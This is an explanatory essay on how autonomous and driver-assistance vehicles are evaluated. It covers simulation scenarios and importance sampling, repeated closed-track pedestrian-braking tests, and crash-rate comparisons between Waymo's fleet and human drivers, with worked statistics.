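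The claim about prediction is that people cannot anticipate a machine's errors from the errors a person would make. This would matter to a tester even if machines reasoned very well, and the evidence for it is stronger. A person who recognises a fire truck still recognises it when it is turned by ten degrees. Few people would mistake a stop sign with four stickers on it for a speed limit sign, or say they are moving left and regularly steer right.

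Licensing human drivers depends on this kind of prediction. An examiner can pass someone after about 40 minutes on the road because they already know a great deal about people. If a candidate stops for a clean stop sign, the examiner can assume without testing that she would also stop for a dirty one. The same assumption could be wrong for a network, and D'Amour and colleagues' experiment suggests that it could be right for one copy of a network but not for another.

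Machine errors can still be predictable in other ways. Researchers know that glare, unusual angles, damaged images and unfamiliar cameras cause errors in neural networks, and they can test each one. A test plan based only on human drivers' crashes would miss many of these conditions. It would include drunkenness and fatigue, which don't affect software, but probably not a motorcycle lying on its side in daylight, which a sober driver would recognise at once.

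## What simulation and scenario tests find

A car that stops for a clean stop sign might drive past a dirty one, so testers have to try both, along with many other variations. Simulation makes this practical. Developers run the driving software in a virtual world, where they can repeat a situation thousands of times with small changes and nobody gets hurt when the car fails. They usually organise these tests around scenarios, which describe a traffic situation and the positions and movements of everyone in it.

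### From a sentence to a pass mark

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, distinguish three levels of scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in ahead". A logical scenario adds a range for each quantity and the frequency of each value. A concrete scenario gives every quantity a single value so a simulator can run it.

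In the second part of their 2026 study, Liu and colleagues worked through the cut-in at all three levels. They reduced it to two numbers, the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move sideways. The other car then keeps a constant speed and follows a fixed curve, so these two numbers determine the whole test. To find which values occur in traffic, the team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of recorded driving.

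They graded each combination by how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision. If the car is closing at speed *v* and the gap is *d*, it needs a deceleration of about *v*²/2*d*, ignoring reaction time. Here are some examples for a closing speed of 4 metres per second, using the team's grade boundaries:

| Gap | Braking needed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 40 metres | 0.2 m/s² | Trivial |
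| 10 metres | 0.8 m/s² | Low risk |
| 3 metres | 2.7 m/s² | Medium risk |
| 1.5 metres | 5.3 m/s² | High risk |
| 1 metre | 8.0 m/s² | Infeasible |

The boundaries come mostly from how hard human drivers braked in the recordings. The last one, 7.06 m/s², is roughly the limit of a tyre's grip on a dry road.

The team discarded the trivial and infeasible cases, chose 36 from the other three grades, and ran each one three times. If the car collides even once in any run, it fails the whole skill. This rule is easy to apply, but it treats a touch at walking pace the same as a crash at full speed, and a car can pass by braking much harder than it needs to.

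### Choosing which cases to run

The simplest way to choose test cases is to draw them at random, with each kind appearing as often as it does in real traffic. The share that end in a crash is then an estimate of the real crash rate. But dangerous events are so rare that most of the computing time goes to simulating uneventful driving.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous events more frequent and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in a fifth of them. Random sampling would need about 50,000 trips to produce one crash. If the tester sets the simulator to produce the cut-in on one trip in ten, 1,000 trips will contain about 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Each crash then gets a weight:

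weight = real probability / simulated probability = (1/10,000) / (1/10) = 1/1,000

The 20 crashes count as 0.02 of a crash in 1,000 trips, which is one in 50,000, the correct rate.

The method is fragile because a single crash can dominate the estimate. Trips without the cut-in are slightly less common in this simulator than in reality, so a crash on one of them has a weight of about 1.1. That one crash would count more than 50 times as much as the other 20 combined. If the car has a rare fault that appears on ordinary-looking trips, the fault probably won't show up in 1,000 trips, and the estimate will be too low.

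*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied this idea to continuous traffic. The team trained AI-controlled background vehicles to create dangerous situations for the tested car, after removing uneventful stretches from the driving data. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, the method keeps moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. The team reported that it made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

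Liu and colleagues' method grew out of this work. At each moment, their program estimates which nearby vehicle is most likely to cause a crash. It makes that vehicle's dangerous moves more probable without altering the other vehicles' behavior. The trip's weight is the product of the weights for all the altered moves.

The program estimates which moves are dangerous by using a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. A bad estimate should not bias the result in the long run, but it can waste many tests. Since learned systems can fail in situations that people find easy, some of their failures may occur in situations the program rarely tests.

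Testers can also search for failures without estimating how often they occur. A genetic algorithm, for example, takes two test cases that nearly caused a crash and combines their settings, such as the gap from one and the speed from the other, to try to produce a worse case. Other programs train the surrounding vehicles to drive aggressively.

These searches find many crashes, but the number of crashes can be misleading. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the results of several search tools. An analysis of 192 crashes found by one tool attributed 151 of them to other vehicles. Another tool produced 52 crashes, but only four were distinct, and the rest repeated those four with extra vehicles that had no effect.

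The opposite mistake is to credit a car for passing a test it could pass without trying to avoid a collision. In an example from Li and colleagues, two cars approach a merge at the same steady speed and can collide only if both are within five metres of the merge point at once. If their distances from that point differ by more than ten metres, an autopilot that ignores the other car will pass.

### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

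Engineers often save effort by testing only the worst case. If a bridge holds a 40-tonne lorry, they don't need to test it with a 20-tonne one. Li and colleagues tested whether this shortcut works for driving software by running eight openly available autopilots in simulation. Four were modular (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL), and four were end-to-end AI systems (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive).

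The tested car had to merge at a yield sign, change lanes, or cross an intersection with either yield signs or traffic lights. Another vehicle approached at the speed limit, and a third stood still beyond the point where the paths met. The researchers ranked one case as harder than another if every safe way of handling the harder case would also be safe in the easier one. Moving either of the other vehicles farther away therefore made a case easier.

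They could also roughly calculate the hardest solvable case. If the tested car needs four seconds to reach the merge point and the other vehicle is approaching at 15 metres per second, that vehicle must start at least 60 metres away. The tested car must also have room to stop behind the stationary vehicle. An autopilot that merges safely in this case should also do so when the approaching vehicle starts 70 metres away.

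Five of the eight autopilots sometimes failed an easier case after passing a harder one:

| Autopilot | Situation | Share of test cases |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser (AI) | Merge | 1.7 percent |
| InterFuser (AI) | Lane change | 3.8 percent |
| Transfuser (AI) | Merge | 4.2 percent |
| LMDrive (AI) | Merge | 4.9 percent |
| MILE (AI) | Traffic lights | 7.3 percent |
| Apollo (modular) | Lane change | 3.9 percent |

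Autoware had no reversals in the lane-change tests because it never changed lanes, so an autopilot's absence from a row does not always mean it performed well.

Another kind of failure was much more common. Seven of the eight autopilots misjudged 47 to 72 percent of cases at intersections with yield signs, where they had to decide whether they had time to go. These failures occurred close to the limit of what was possible, where a careful tester would look, while the reversals occurred in cases that a tester would normally skip. If the car would fail 5 percent of 10,000 skipped cases, the tester would miss 500 failures, and the hard cases that the car passed would not help to locate them.

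The researchers also found that an autopilot's behaviour could depend on the speed at which a test began. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it had slowed to that speed after starting to brake at 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22 metres. Seven of the eight autopilots braked inconsistently in this way. A successful stop from a high speed therefore does not show that the car can stop from each lower speed it passed through.

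These were open research systems, so the percentages may not apply to commercial robotaxis. The problem extends beyond these systems, though, because any inference from tested cases to untested ones assumes some regularity in the software. Li and colleagues recommend designing software to have that regularity. For example, braking at a constant rate would remove the inconsistency in stopping distance. But they find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee consistent choices in an end-to-end AI system.

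### An open-source car in simulated traffic

The October 2026 assessment by Liu and colleagues combines scenario tests with simulated traffic. A first version appeared in their May 2025 paper. They assessed Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in a simulated copy of the Mcity test site. The system's operating domain was urban streets with a 30-mile-an-hour limit, in daytime and sunny or cloudy weather.

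The first half of the assessment resembles a driving licence test. It covers 14 skills in 783 cases. Autoware failed eight of the skills and passed six: handling a cut-in, following another car, responding to a car drifting over from the next lane, stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, passing a badly stopped car, and obeying a traffic light.

| Skill | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
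| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79 percent |
| Responding to an oncoming car that drifts into the lane | 71 percent |
| Responding to a car turning left across its path | 56 percent |
| Responding to a car entering a roundabout | 46 percent |
| Turning right | 32 percent |
| Entering a roundabout | 7 percent |
| Responding to a car turning right ahead | 3 percent |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 3 percent |

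Even the passing results had problems. Autoware overreacted in 81 percent of the cut-in runs, which could cause a following driver to hit it from behind.

The results also show that the same case can end differently from one run to the next. In the left-turn test, each case ran three times, and 7 of the 273 runs ended in a collision. Because seven is not a multiple of three, at least one case must have produced both a pass and a crash. Three runs can easily miss this variation, since a case with a one-in-three chance of crashing on each run still has a 30 percent chance of passing all three. Such random variation might explain some of the reversals that Li and colleagues found, but it would also make a single pass less informative.

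Liu and colleagues choose the number of cases for each skill to give 95 percent confidence that a car which passes them all will avoid collisions across the whole range. To calculate this number, they assume that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. The easier the case, the wider the range they count as similar. Li's results cast doubt on this assumption for AI-based autopilots. It may be more reasonable for Autoware, which had no reversals in Li's tests, though its inconsistent braking is a reason for caution.

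The second half of the assessment estimates Autoware's crash rate. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of the site in simulated traffic. The simulation made dangerous events more frequent, and the results were then weighted to correct for this. The estimated rate was one crash in about 330 miles, compared with one in about 330,000 miles for human drivers, so Autoware's rate was about 1,000 times as high.

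That comparison is meaningful only if the simulated drivers crash about as often as real ones. They did, with 2.93 crashes per million miles compared with 3.00 for real drivers. However, the team had adjusted how often the simulated drivers made mistakes until the pattern of crashes resembled the real one. The close match is partly a result of that adjustment, so it is weak evidence that these drivers behave realistically around an autonomous car.

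Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. They also bypassed the car's perception system and gave its planning software the true position of every object. The estimate therefore excludes crashes that a missed pedestrian or misread sign would have caused.

The simulated traffic exposed a fault that nobody had designed a test for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one particular position relative to the Autoware vehicle, Autoware tried to plan a new path around it and got stuck. The team reported the fault and the developers fixed it. In another case, Autoware stopped at a green light for a crossing car that had a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights. The developers had already described this limitation in the manual.

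Researchers disagree about whether to count crashes in which another driver was at fault. Autoware did not slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, and Liu and colleagues treat this as a weakness to correct. Li and colleagues would exclude many such crashes, arguing that an autopilot has not failed if another vehicle runs a stop sign and hits it. Both approaches are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. A regulator who wants fewer injuries will want to know about every crash, while an engineer looking for defects needs to know which ones the car could have avoided. Two laboratories that count crashes differently could run the same simulation and publish different failure rates.

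### Scenarios from language models

A person can describe the kinds of situation that matter, but writing thousands of unusual ones by hand is impractical. Hodge and colleagues at the University of York use a language model to write them for testing autonomous robots. The model receives the system's requirements and descriptions of the robot and its surroundings, then writes a scenario that includes the position of each obstacle. A second language model criticises the scenario, and the first revises it. A simulator runs the revised scenario and scores the robot's performance. If the scenario was revealing, the program writes more like it; otherwise it tries something new.

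Language models can add general knowledge that a random generator lacks, such as which objects belong together in a warehouse. The team reports that its method found more unusual cases and hazards than the methods it was compared with. The method runs on a laptop, so small companies could use it too.

However, finding more hazards than a random generator does is a modest standard. A language model learns from what people have written, so it may be better at combining familiar hazards in new ways than at producing one that nobody has described. It can also write a scenario that sounds plausible but could never happen, and the second model may make the same mistake.

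### What the simulator leaves out

Every scenario begins with something that somebody recorded or imagined. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that designers cannot model aspects of the world they do not know about, so they have to rely on their expectations. A simulator can still reveal unexpected faults if it contains the elements that trigger them. The roundabout fault required only ordinary vehicles in an ordinary roundabout, but Cruise's bus fault could not have appeared in a simulator without articulated buses.

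The rules of a test can exclude hazards too. In the Michigan assessment, a scenario ends when the car hits something, so the test could not have revealed the worst part of Cruise's accident in October 2023, when the car dragged a woman after the collision. The 14 skills also cover only the crash types that made up 63 percent of crashes reported in the local county in 2021.

The second limit is the "reality gap", the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens on the road. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) traces it to small differences in sensor noise, weather and the behaviour of traffic. For instance, a simulation may leave out dirt on a camera lens or pedestrians who change their minds halfway across the road.

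*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) describes two ways that differences between simulation and reality can mislead testers. A simulator that is less demanding than real driving hides real failures, which creates false confidence. Simulators can also produce failures that never happen on the road, leading engineers to look for defects that do not exist. The survey reports that failures found in simulation may recur only partly on a physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system.

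*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes an attempt to measure the gap between simulation and the real world and find its causes. The researchers ran hundreds of tests with matching road layouts and obstacle positions in four settings: pure simulation, two intermediate settings that combined physical equipment with simulation, and the real world. They compared perception, the vehicle's response to commands, and its overall behaviour. If a failure disappears from one setting to the next, the likely cause is whatever changed between them.

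Running the same cases in every setting matters because researchers who repeat only the simulated failures on a real vehicle can count false alarms but will not find failures that did not appear in simulation.

Liu and colleagues drove a real Lincoln running Autoware around the Mcity track among virtual vehicles. The real car had various crashes with them, as the virtual car had in the full simulation. But the other drivers were still simulated, and the software again received the true positions of objects. The experiment therefore did not test sensor data or human behaviour, which the team names as the main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

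### How much testing is enough

Even with a perfect simulator, testers would have to decide when to stop, and there is no agreed measure of coverage. The most familiar candidate is distance, and Waymo had driven 10 billion simulated miles by 2019. Li and colleagues argue that safety figures based on distance may be superficial, because what matters is how many conflicts the car met and how it handled them. The Carla simulator's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so a car following random routes could drive a very long way and rarely encounter one.

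Counting scenarios has a similar weakness, since many of them may be the same test with a different car in the background. An alternative is to measure the share of possible cases that the tests cover, but this requires a list of the possible cases and a rule for how far each result extends. Li and colleagues separate coverage of road layouts from coverage of movements, and a high score on one is not evidence of a high score on the other. They can calculate coverage of movements in simple encounters with one approaching vehicle, but only if the autopilot behaves consistently. The 95 percent confidence in the Michigan assessment depends on a similar condition.

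### Cases that nobody could stage on a road

Some tests are possible only in simulation, which gives developers a strong reply to these criticisms. In the Michigan assessment, a simulated pedestrian suddenly crossed the road in front of Autoware in 99 runs, and Autoware hit the pedestrian in 78 of them. Running this test with a real person would be unethical. Waiting for such events on public roads would take far too long, and developers would find the fault only after the car hit someone. On a track, a robotic platform can move a dummy into the car's path, but this is slow. When the same team tested a Tesla that way, the team had time for only five cases per skill.

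The reply shows that simulation is necessary, which few critics dispute, but not that its results are accurate. The most dangerous situations also have the least real data for checking a simulator. There are many recordings of drivers following another car at a steady distance, but very few of a child running out four metres ahead, and even fewer of how an autonomous car's sensors respond when that happens.

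The missing data matters less when the car fails a test than when it passes. Autoware's developers could find the roundabout fault in their own code and fix it, regardless of the simulator's flaws. When the car passes, engineers have no fault to find, so they can be no more confident in the car than they are that the simulator represents that situation correctly.

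## What repeated tests of real cars on closed tracks find

The Michigan simulations left out perception, but a closed-track test uses a real car with its own cameras and brakes. Testers repeat each run under nearly constant conditions to check whether a car that passes once will pass again.

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, describes how tightly testers can control a run. AAA drove four cars at 25 miles an hour towards an adult-sized dummy, at night and without street lights. A satellite-guided platform carried the dummy across the road at walking pace, timed so that a car that did not slow down would hit it with the middle of its bumper. AAA repeated any run in which the car's speed was off by more than 1 mile an hour or the dummy strayed more than 10 centimetres from its path. The driver released the accelerator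 when the car gave a warning, but did not brake or steer.

Each car made five valid runs with the dummy in ordinary clothing:

| Car | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Tesla Model 3 | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Hit at 9 mph |
| Honda Accord | Hit at 25 mph | Hit at 11 mph | Avoided | Hit at 25 mph | Avoided |
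| Chevrolet Malibu | Hit at 7 mph | Hit at 22 mph | Avoided | Hit at 13 mph | Hit at 24 mph |

In 2019, earlier versions of the same models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs without giving any warning. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs. That is a large improvement, but the Accord was inconsistent. It stopped more than a metre short of the dummy in two runs and didn't respond at all in two others. A single test of the Accord would have had a 40 percent chance of success.

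### What five passes are worth

Even the Camry's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a car fails 10 percent of the time and each run is independent. Its chance of passing five runs in a row is:

0.9⁵ = 0.59

A tester who requires five clean runs will therefore pass this car 59 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take 29 runs. At 95 percent confidence, five passes rule out only failure rates above 45 percent. But a single failure proves that the car can hit a pedestrian in those conditions.

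Repeated runs of one car cannot reveal a fault that only other cars have. Suppose one car in ten always fails and the other nine never do. A tester who picks one car at random has a 90 percent chance of seeing only passes, whether the car is run five times or fifty. Running five different cars once each would give a 41 percent chance of finding a bad one. AAA tested one car of each model, so its results don't show whether another Accord would do better.

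### Three cars of the same model

Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, compared three 2018 Model 3s rented through a car-sharing service. They gave each car ten runs in each of four tests, one on a public highway and three on a track, and randomised the order of the track runs.

The test that looked hardest used Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on a stretch where the lane markings ended before two sharp curves. The driver ignored every request to take the wheel. All 30 runs ended in a safe stop, but the first request came from 13 to 383 metres into the curves, or about 1 to 24 seconds at 35 miles an hour. One car produced both extremes, with five early requests and five very late ones. A tester who recorded only whether the car stopped safely would have missed this variation.

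The cars did worse on tests that look easier. In one test, a driver using cruise control nudged the steering wheel so that the car drifted towards the edge of the road. In half of the 28 usable runs, the car neither warned the driver nor steered back.

Another test simulated roadworks, with a yellow line and a row of cones closing a lane. Two cars avoided the cones in all ten runs, while the third headed for them in all ten and the driver had to steer away. Because each car behaved the same way every time, repeating the test with only one of them would have given a result that seemed reliable but was misleading about the model.

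The car that failed had a newer computer, all-wheel drive and a software update installed the evening before testing began. Any of these, or a fault in that particular car, could explain the difference. The study's text and appendix also give different software versions for some of the cars. Bauchwitz and Cummings acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes, but they argue that the variation matters anyway because certification does not account for it. That is a fair point for a regulator, since cars of the same model on the road often differ in hardware and software. To fix the fault, though, an engineer would need an experiment that separates the possible causes.

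Other manufacturers' cars also showed this variation. *Developing a Standardized Performance Evaluation of Vehicles with Automated Driving Features* describes track tests of seven of the most automated production cars available in 2018, from six manufacturers. Performance varied considerably between manufacturers and between repeated trials of the same model. The project's report, *Standardized Performance Evaluation of Vehicles with Automated Capabilities*, adds that specific road features affected the results.

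### Two hundred runs at a dummy

In September 2026, Cummings told Physics Today that her team had recently driven cars at an inflatable dummy "a couple hundred times" at 40 miles an hour. She said the tests showed that one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. The interview does not name the study, but her description closely matches an earlier study.

Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022), in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, tested three cars from each of two 2021 models, which they called A and B. They made 243 runs in bright sun with adaptive cruise control and automatic steering on. If Cummings was referring to these tests, her remark about cars on the market is based on models that are now five years old.

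Model A did not detect the dummy, warn the driver or brake in any of its 120 runs. Model B detected the dummy in 122 of 123 runs and braked automatically in 103. Two of the Model B cars braked very consistently, but the third braked in only about 60 percent of its runs and typically detected the dummy about 30 metres later than the others. Each Model B car also accelerated by itself once with the dummy ahead.

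The braking results are harder to interpret than the detection results. For safety, the team timed the dummy to just clear the car's path even if the car did not slow down. A system that correctly predicted a near miss might reasonably keep going, although a careful human driver would probably slow down. The dummy's timing doesn't explain why one Model B car detected it so much later than the other two.

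The team suggested that poorly calibrated cameras might explain some of the variation in its highway tests, and the same fault could affect pedestrian detection. Before AAA's tests, dealers had calibrated the sensors on every car except the Tesla, whose manufacturer said this was unnecessary. AAA's results therefore describe well-maintained cars, while the rented cars may be closer to what people drive.

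### When a quarter of a second changes the result

Runs that look identical may differ slightly in timing, and a small difference can matter if the software uses a fixed threshold. *Assessment in Specific SAE Level 2-equipped Vehicle Crash-imminent Scenarios* (Kefauver, 2026) presents NHTSA-funded track tests of this effect at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. The team used crash data to choose scenarios, then drove them with the assistance systems switched on. In one scenario, the vehicle ahead moved aside and suddenly revealed another vehicle or object.

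In one run at 45 miles an hour, the obstacle came fully into view 1.74 seconds before the car would have hit it, and the emergency brakes engaged. In another run that interval was 1.48 seconds, and the brakes did not engage. Kefauver put the threshold for emergency braking at about 1.7 seconds for all the vehicles tested, but the manufacturers' strategies differed. One car used its driver-assistance system to slow down before emergency braking, while another relied more on a late warning and hard braking.

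A threshold like this could make a consistent car look random. AAA's rules let the dummy's speed vary by 8 percent, so two valid runs were not quite identical. Testers can tell whether the car is consistent or random by changing the timing in small steps and repeating each step several times. If the car always brakes above a certain time and never below it, they have found a limit they can describe to drivers. If the results stay mixed at every step, something else is varying.

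### Learning to pass the test

Publishing a test gives manufacturers a reason to prepare for it. NHTSA, for example, uses its *New Car Assessment Program* to tell buyers which cars have assistance systems that pass its tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit backed by insurers, also publishes ratings.

In the institute's 2022 night test, more than half of 23 cars failed to detect the dummy or slowed down too late, according to Fortune (2022). Two years later, the institute's David Aylor told Michigan Public (2024) that many systems now earned its top rating, up from a handful a few years earlier. He credited better cameras for some of the night-time progress. But manufacturers may also have tuned their software to the speeds, dummies and clothing used in the tests.

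Testers can look for such tuning by changing something that the usual test keeps fixed. AAA repeated its runs with the dummy in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers wear. In daylight, the clothing did no harm. At night, the results split:

| Car | Avoided in ordinary clothing | Avoided in high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
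| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The overall success rate rose from 60 to 65 percent, even though the Accord no longer detected the dummy at all. With so few runs, the Accord's result could be chance. It responded in three of its ten night runs, all with ordinary clothing. If clothing made no difference, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of all three responses falling in that group. But the IIHS found something similar with another Honda, the CR-V. Streetsblog USA (2025) reported that the CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 hit a dummy wearing reflective strips in every run.

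These results suggest that a pass with an ordinary dummy is weak evidence of how the car will respond to a road worker at night. They do not prove that anyone tuned a car to a test, because reflective material might confuse a camera even if no one did.

Tuning can also save lives if the test resembles a common fatal crash. A tester could discourage manufacturers from preparing only for the published cases by choosing the clothing, speed and starting position at random on the day. But results from different years would then be harder to compare. AAA could measure the improvement since 2019 because it had kept the main scenario the same.

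### What a pass leaves out

Tests at 25 miles an hour leave out the speeds at which most pedestrians die. More than 80 percent of US pedestrian deaths between 2018 and 2022 were on roads with limits of at least 35 miles an hour, according to Streetsblog USA (2025). Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs more than three times as far to brake from 45 miles an hour as from 25. AAA also tested emergency braking at higher speeds in 2022 and found that it did not reliably prevent crashes, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2022).

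A pass can also depend on the test driver's reaction. In daylight, the Tesla that AAA tested avoided the ordinary dummy in three of five runs without using its emergency brakes. The car warned the driver, who lifted off the accelerator, and the electric motor slowed the car. The warnings came 25 to 27 metres from the dummy, but the car needed more than 30 metres to stop at the measured rate of slowing. The dummy had therefore presumably walked clear, with 14 to 22 centimetres to spare. A distracted driver might not have lifted off in time.

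Dummies are also simpler than people. They cross at a steady pace, while a real pedestrian might hesitate or turn back. A car might fail to brake for an inflatable figure hanging from a cord but brake for a real person, because the two look different. It could also brake for the dummy but not for the person, especially if developers trained or tuned the software using similar dummies.

Most of these results come from tests of driver-assistance systems, so they are not estimates of how often a robotaxi would hit someone. Outside researchers can rent a Tesla or a Honda, but they would need Waymo's cooperation to run the same tests on one of its cars.

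Even so, track tests have an advantage over much of the other evidence because the testers choose the cases and record the failures themselves, whereas a recall filing usually depends on the company's own account. Another laboratory can also repeat the test, and buyers can compare cars tested with the same dummy at the same speed.

### A driving test for machines

Some researchers want to turn such tests into a licensing exam. The idea had appeared in the opinion pages of the New York Times by 2016, according to EE Times' *When Your Teenage Robot Can Drive* (2019). Henry Liu, whose Michigan team assessed Autoware, has proposed a basic driving test for autonomous vehicles. In Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*, he argued that the test would not hold back innovation, because a company confident enough to deploy its cars widely should find it easy.

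This is a good argument for a minimum standard, because an exam could keep a car with an obvious weakness off the road even if it could not establish the car's death rate. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) also argues that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. But public trust is useful only if the exam can distinguish good systems from bad ones.

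Military pilots' qualifications, like driving licences, depend on what examiners already know about people. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* describes qualification as based largely on a commanding officer's trust in the pilot's judgement when conditions become abnormal. An examiner testing a machine would need other evidence of how it would behave in situations the exam doesn't cover.

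It is also unclear what the licence would cover. A person's licence covers one driver, whose abilities usually change slowly, but a licence for driving software might cover thousands of cars. The Model 3 tests are a reason to examine more than one of those cars. Regulators would also have to decide which software updates require a new exam.

Alternatively, an authority could license a system only for the operating conditions identified in testing, and developers would keep collecting evidence while it was in use. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), a study for the US Department of Defense, describes this as one version of licensing, which it examines because such systems are impractical to test comprehensively.

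Under this approach, the Malibu's pedestrian braking might be licensed for daylight, when it avoided the dummy in all ten of AAA's runs, but not for darkness, when it hit the dummy in six out of ten. The braking would still need more daylight testing before it was licensed, because a car that fails 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of passing ten runs in a row.

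## What the crash records of deployed fleets show

Once a fleet carries passengers, researchers can count its crashes instead of predicting them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is far enough to compare their rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers, but not their rate of deaths.

### How a comparison works

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. In the United States, the crash counts for automated cars come from reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order has required since 2021. Companies must report crashes that happen while the automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. At first they had to report any physical contact, but in June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold to roughly the level at which people report crashes to the police. A fall in reports after that date therefore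 doesn't show that the cars improved.

Human crashes come mostly from police records, which leave out most scrapes. A fair comparison therefore needs the same severity threshold on both sides, as well as similar places and roads. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study that has not yet been through peer review, narrowed the federal reports like this:

| Step | Left |
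|---|---|
| Reports from all companies, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation on and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes a reasonable person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Waymo's share of those | 89 |
| Waymo cars with no human driver | 64 |

Waymo's driverless cars covered 49.957 million miles in that period. In the same urban areas, human drivers had 901,525 crash involvements in 221.992 billion miles. The human figures exclude freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not drive on freeways at the time.

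Waymo: 64 / 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles

Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.32, or 68 percent fewer crashes. Chance affects this result mainly through the smaller count, since with slightly different luck Waymo might have had 55 crashes or 75. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96/√64), about 1.28, gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, the same interval that Teoh and colleagues published. The true reduction could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 75 percent.

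The results by city vary a good deal:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76 percent lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35 percent lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71 percent lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3 percent higher |

The Austin figure means very little, because one fewer crash would have made it a 48 percent reduction. Waymo also drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, where human drivers crash often. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the expected number of crashes from 203 to 192 and the overall reduction from 68 to 67 percent.

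A less obvious mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. A fleet's count includes every crash involving one of its cars, but most crashes involve two vehicles. In 2022, the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the lower figure would make the fleet look about 70 percent worse than it was.

### Waymo's own figures

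Waymo publishes its own comparison for five metropolitan areas, again without freeways:

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where average human drivers would have had 58. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's staff, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles, but no journal has reviewed the newer totals. The estimated reduction in injury crashes has barely changed as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives 80 percent at 7.1 million miles, and *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives 79 percent at 56.7 million. Teoh and colleagues,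 who counted differently, estimated 81 percent.

### Who has the data

The agreement between the IIHS and Waymo findings is encouraging, but the findings are not fully independent. Both rely on Waymo for mileage data and crash descriptions. Waymo can also consult its own video and sensor records, while Teoh and colleagues worked from public descriptions, nearly all of them redacted in part.

Jang tested how much the companies' wording matters by having a language model classify the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party. The model classified only seven of these crashes that way based on the text.

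Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on the crash descriptions submitted to the federal database. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. But NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, says its members still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

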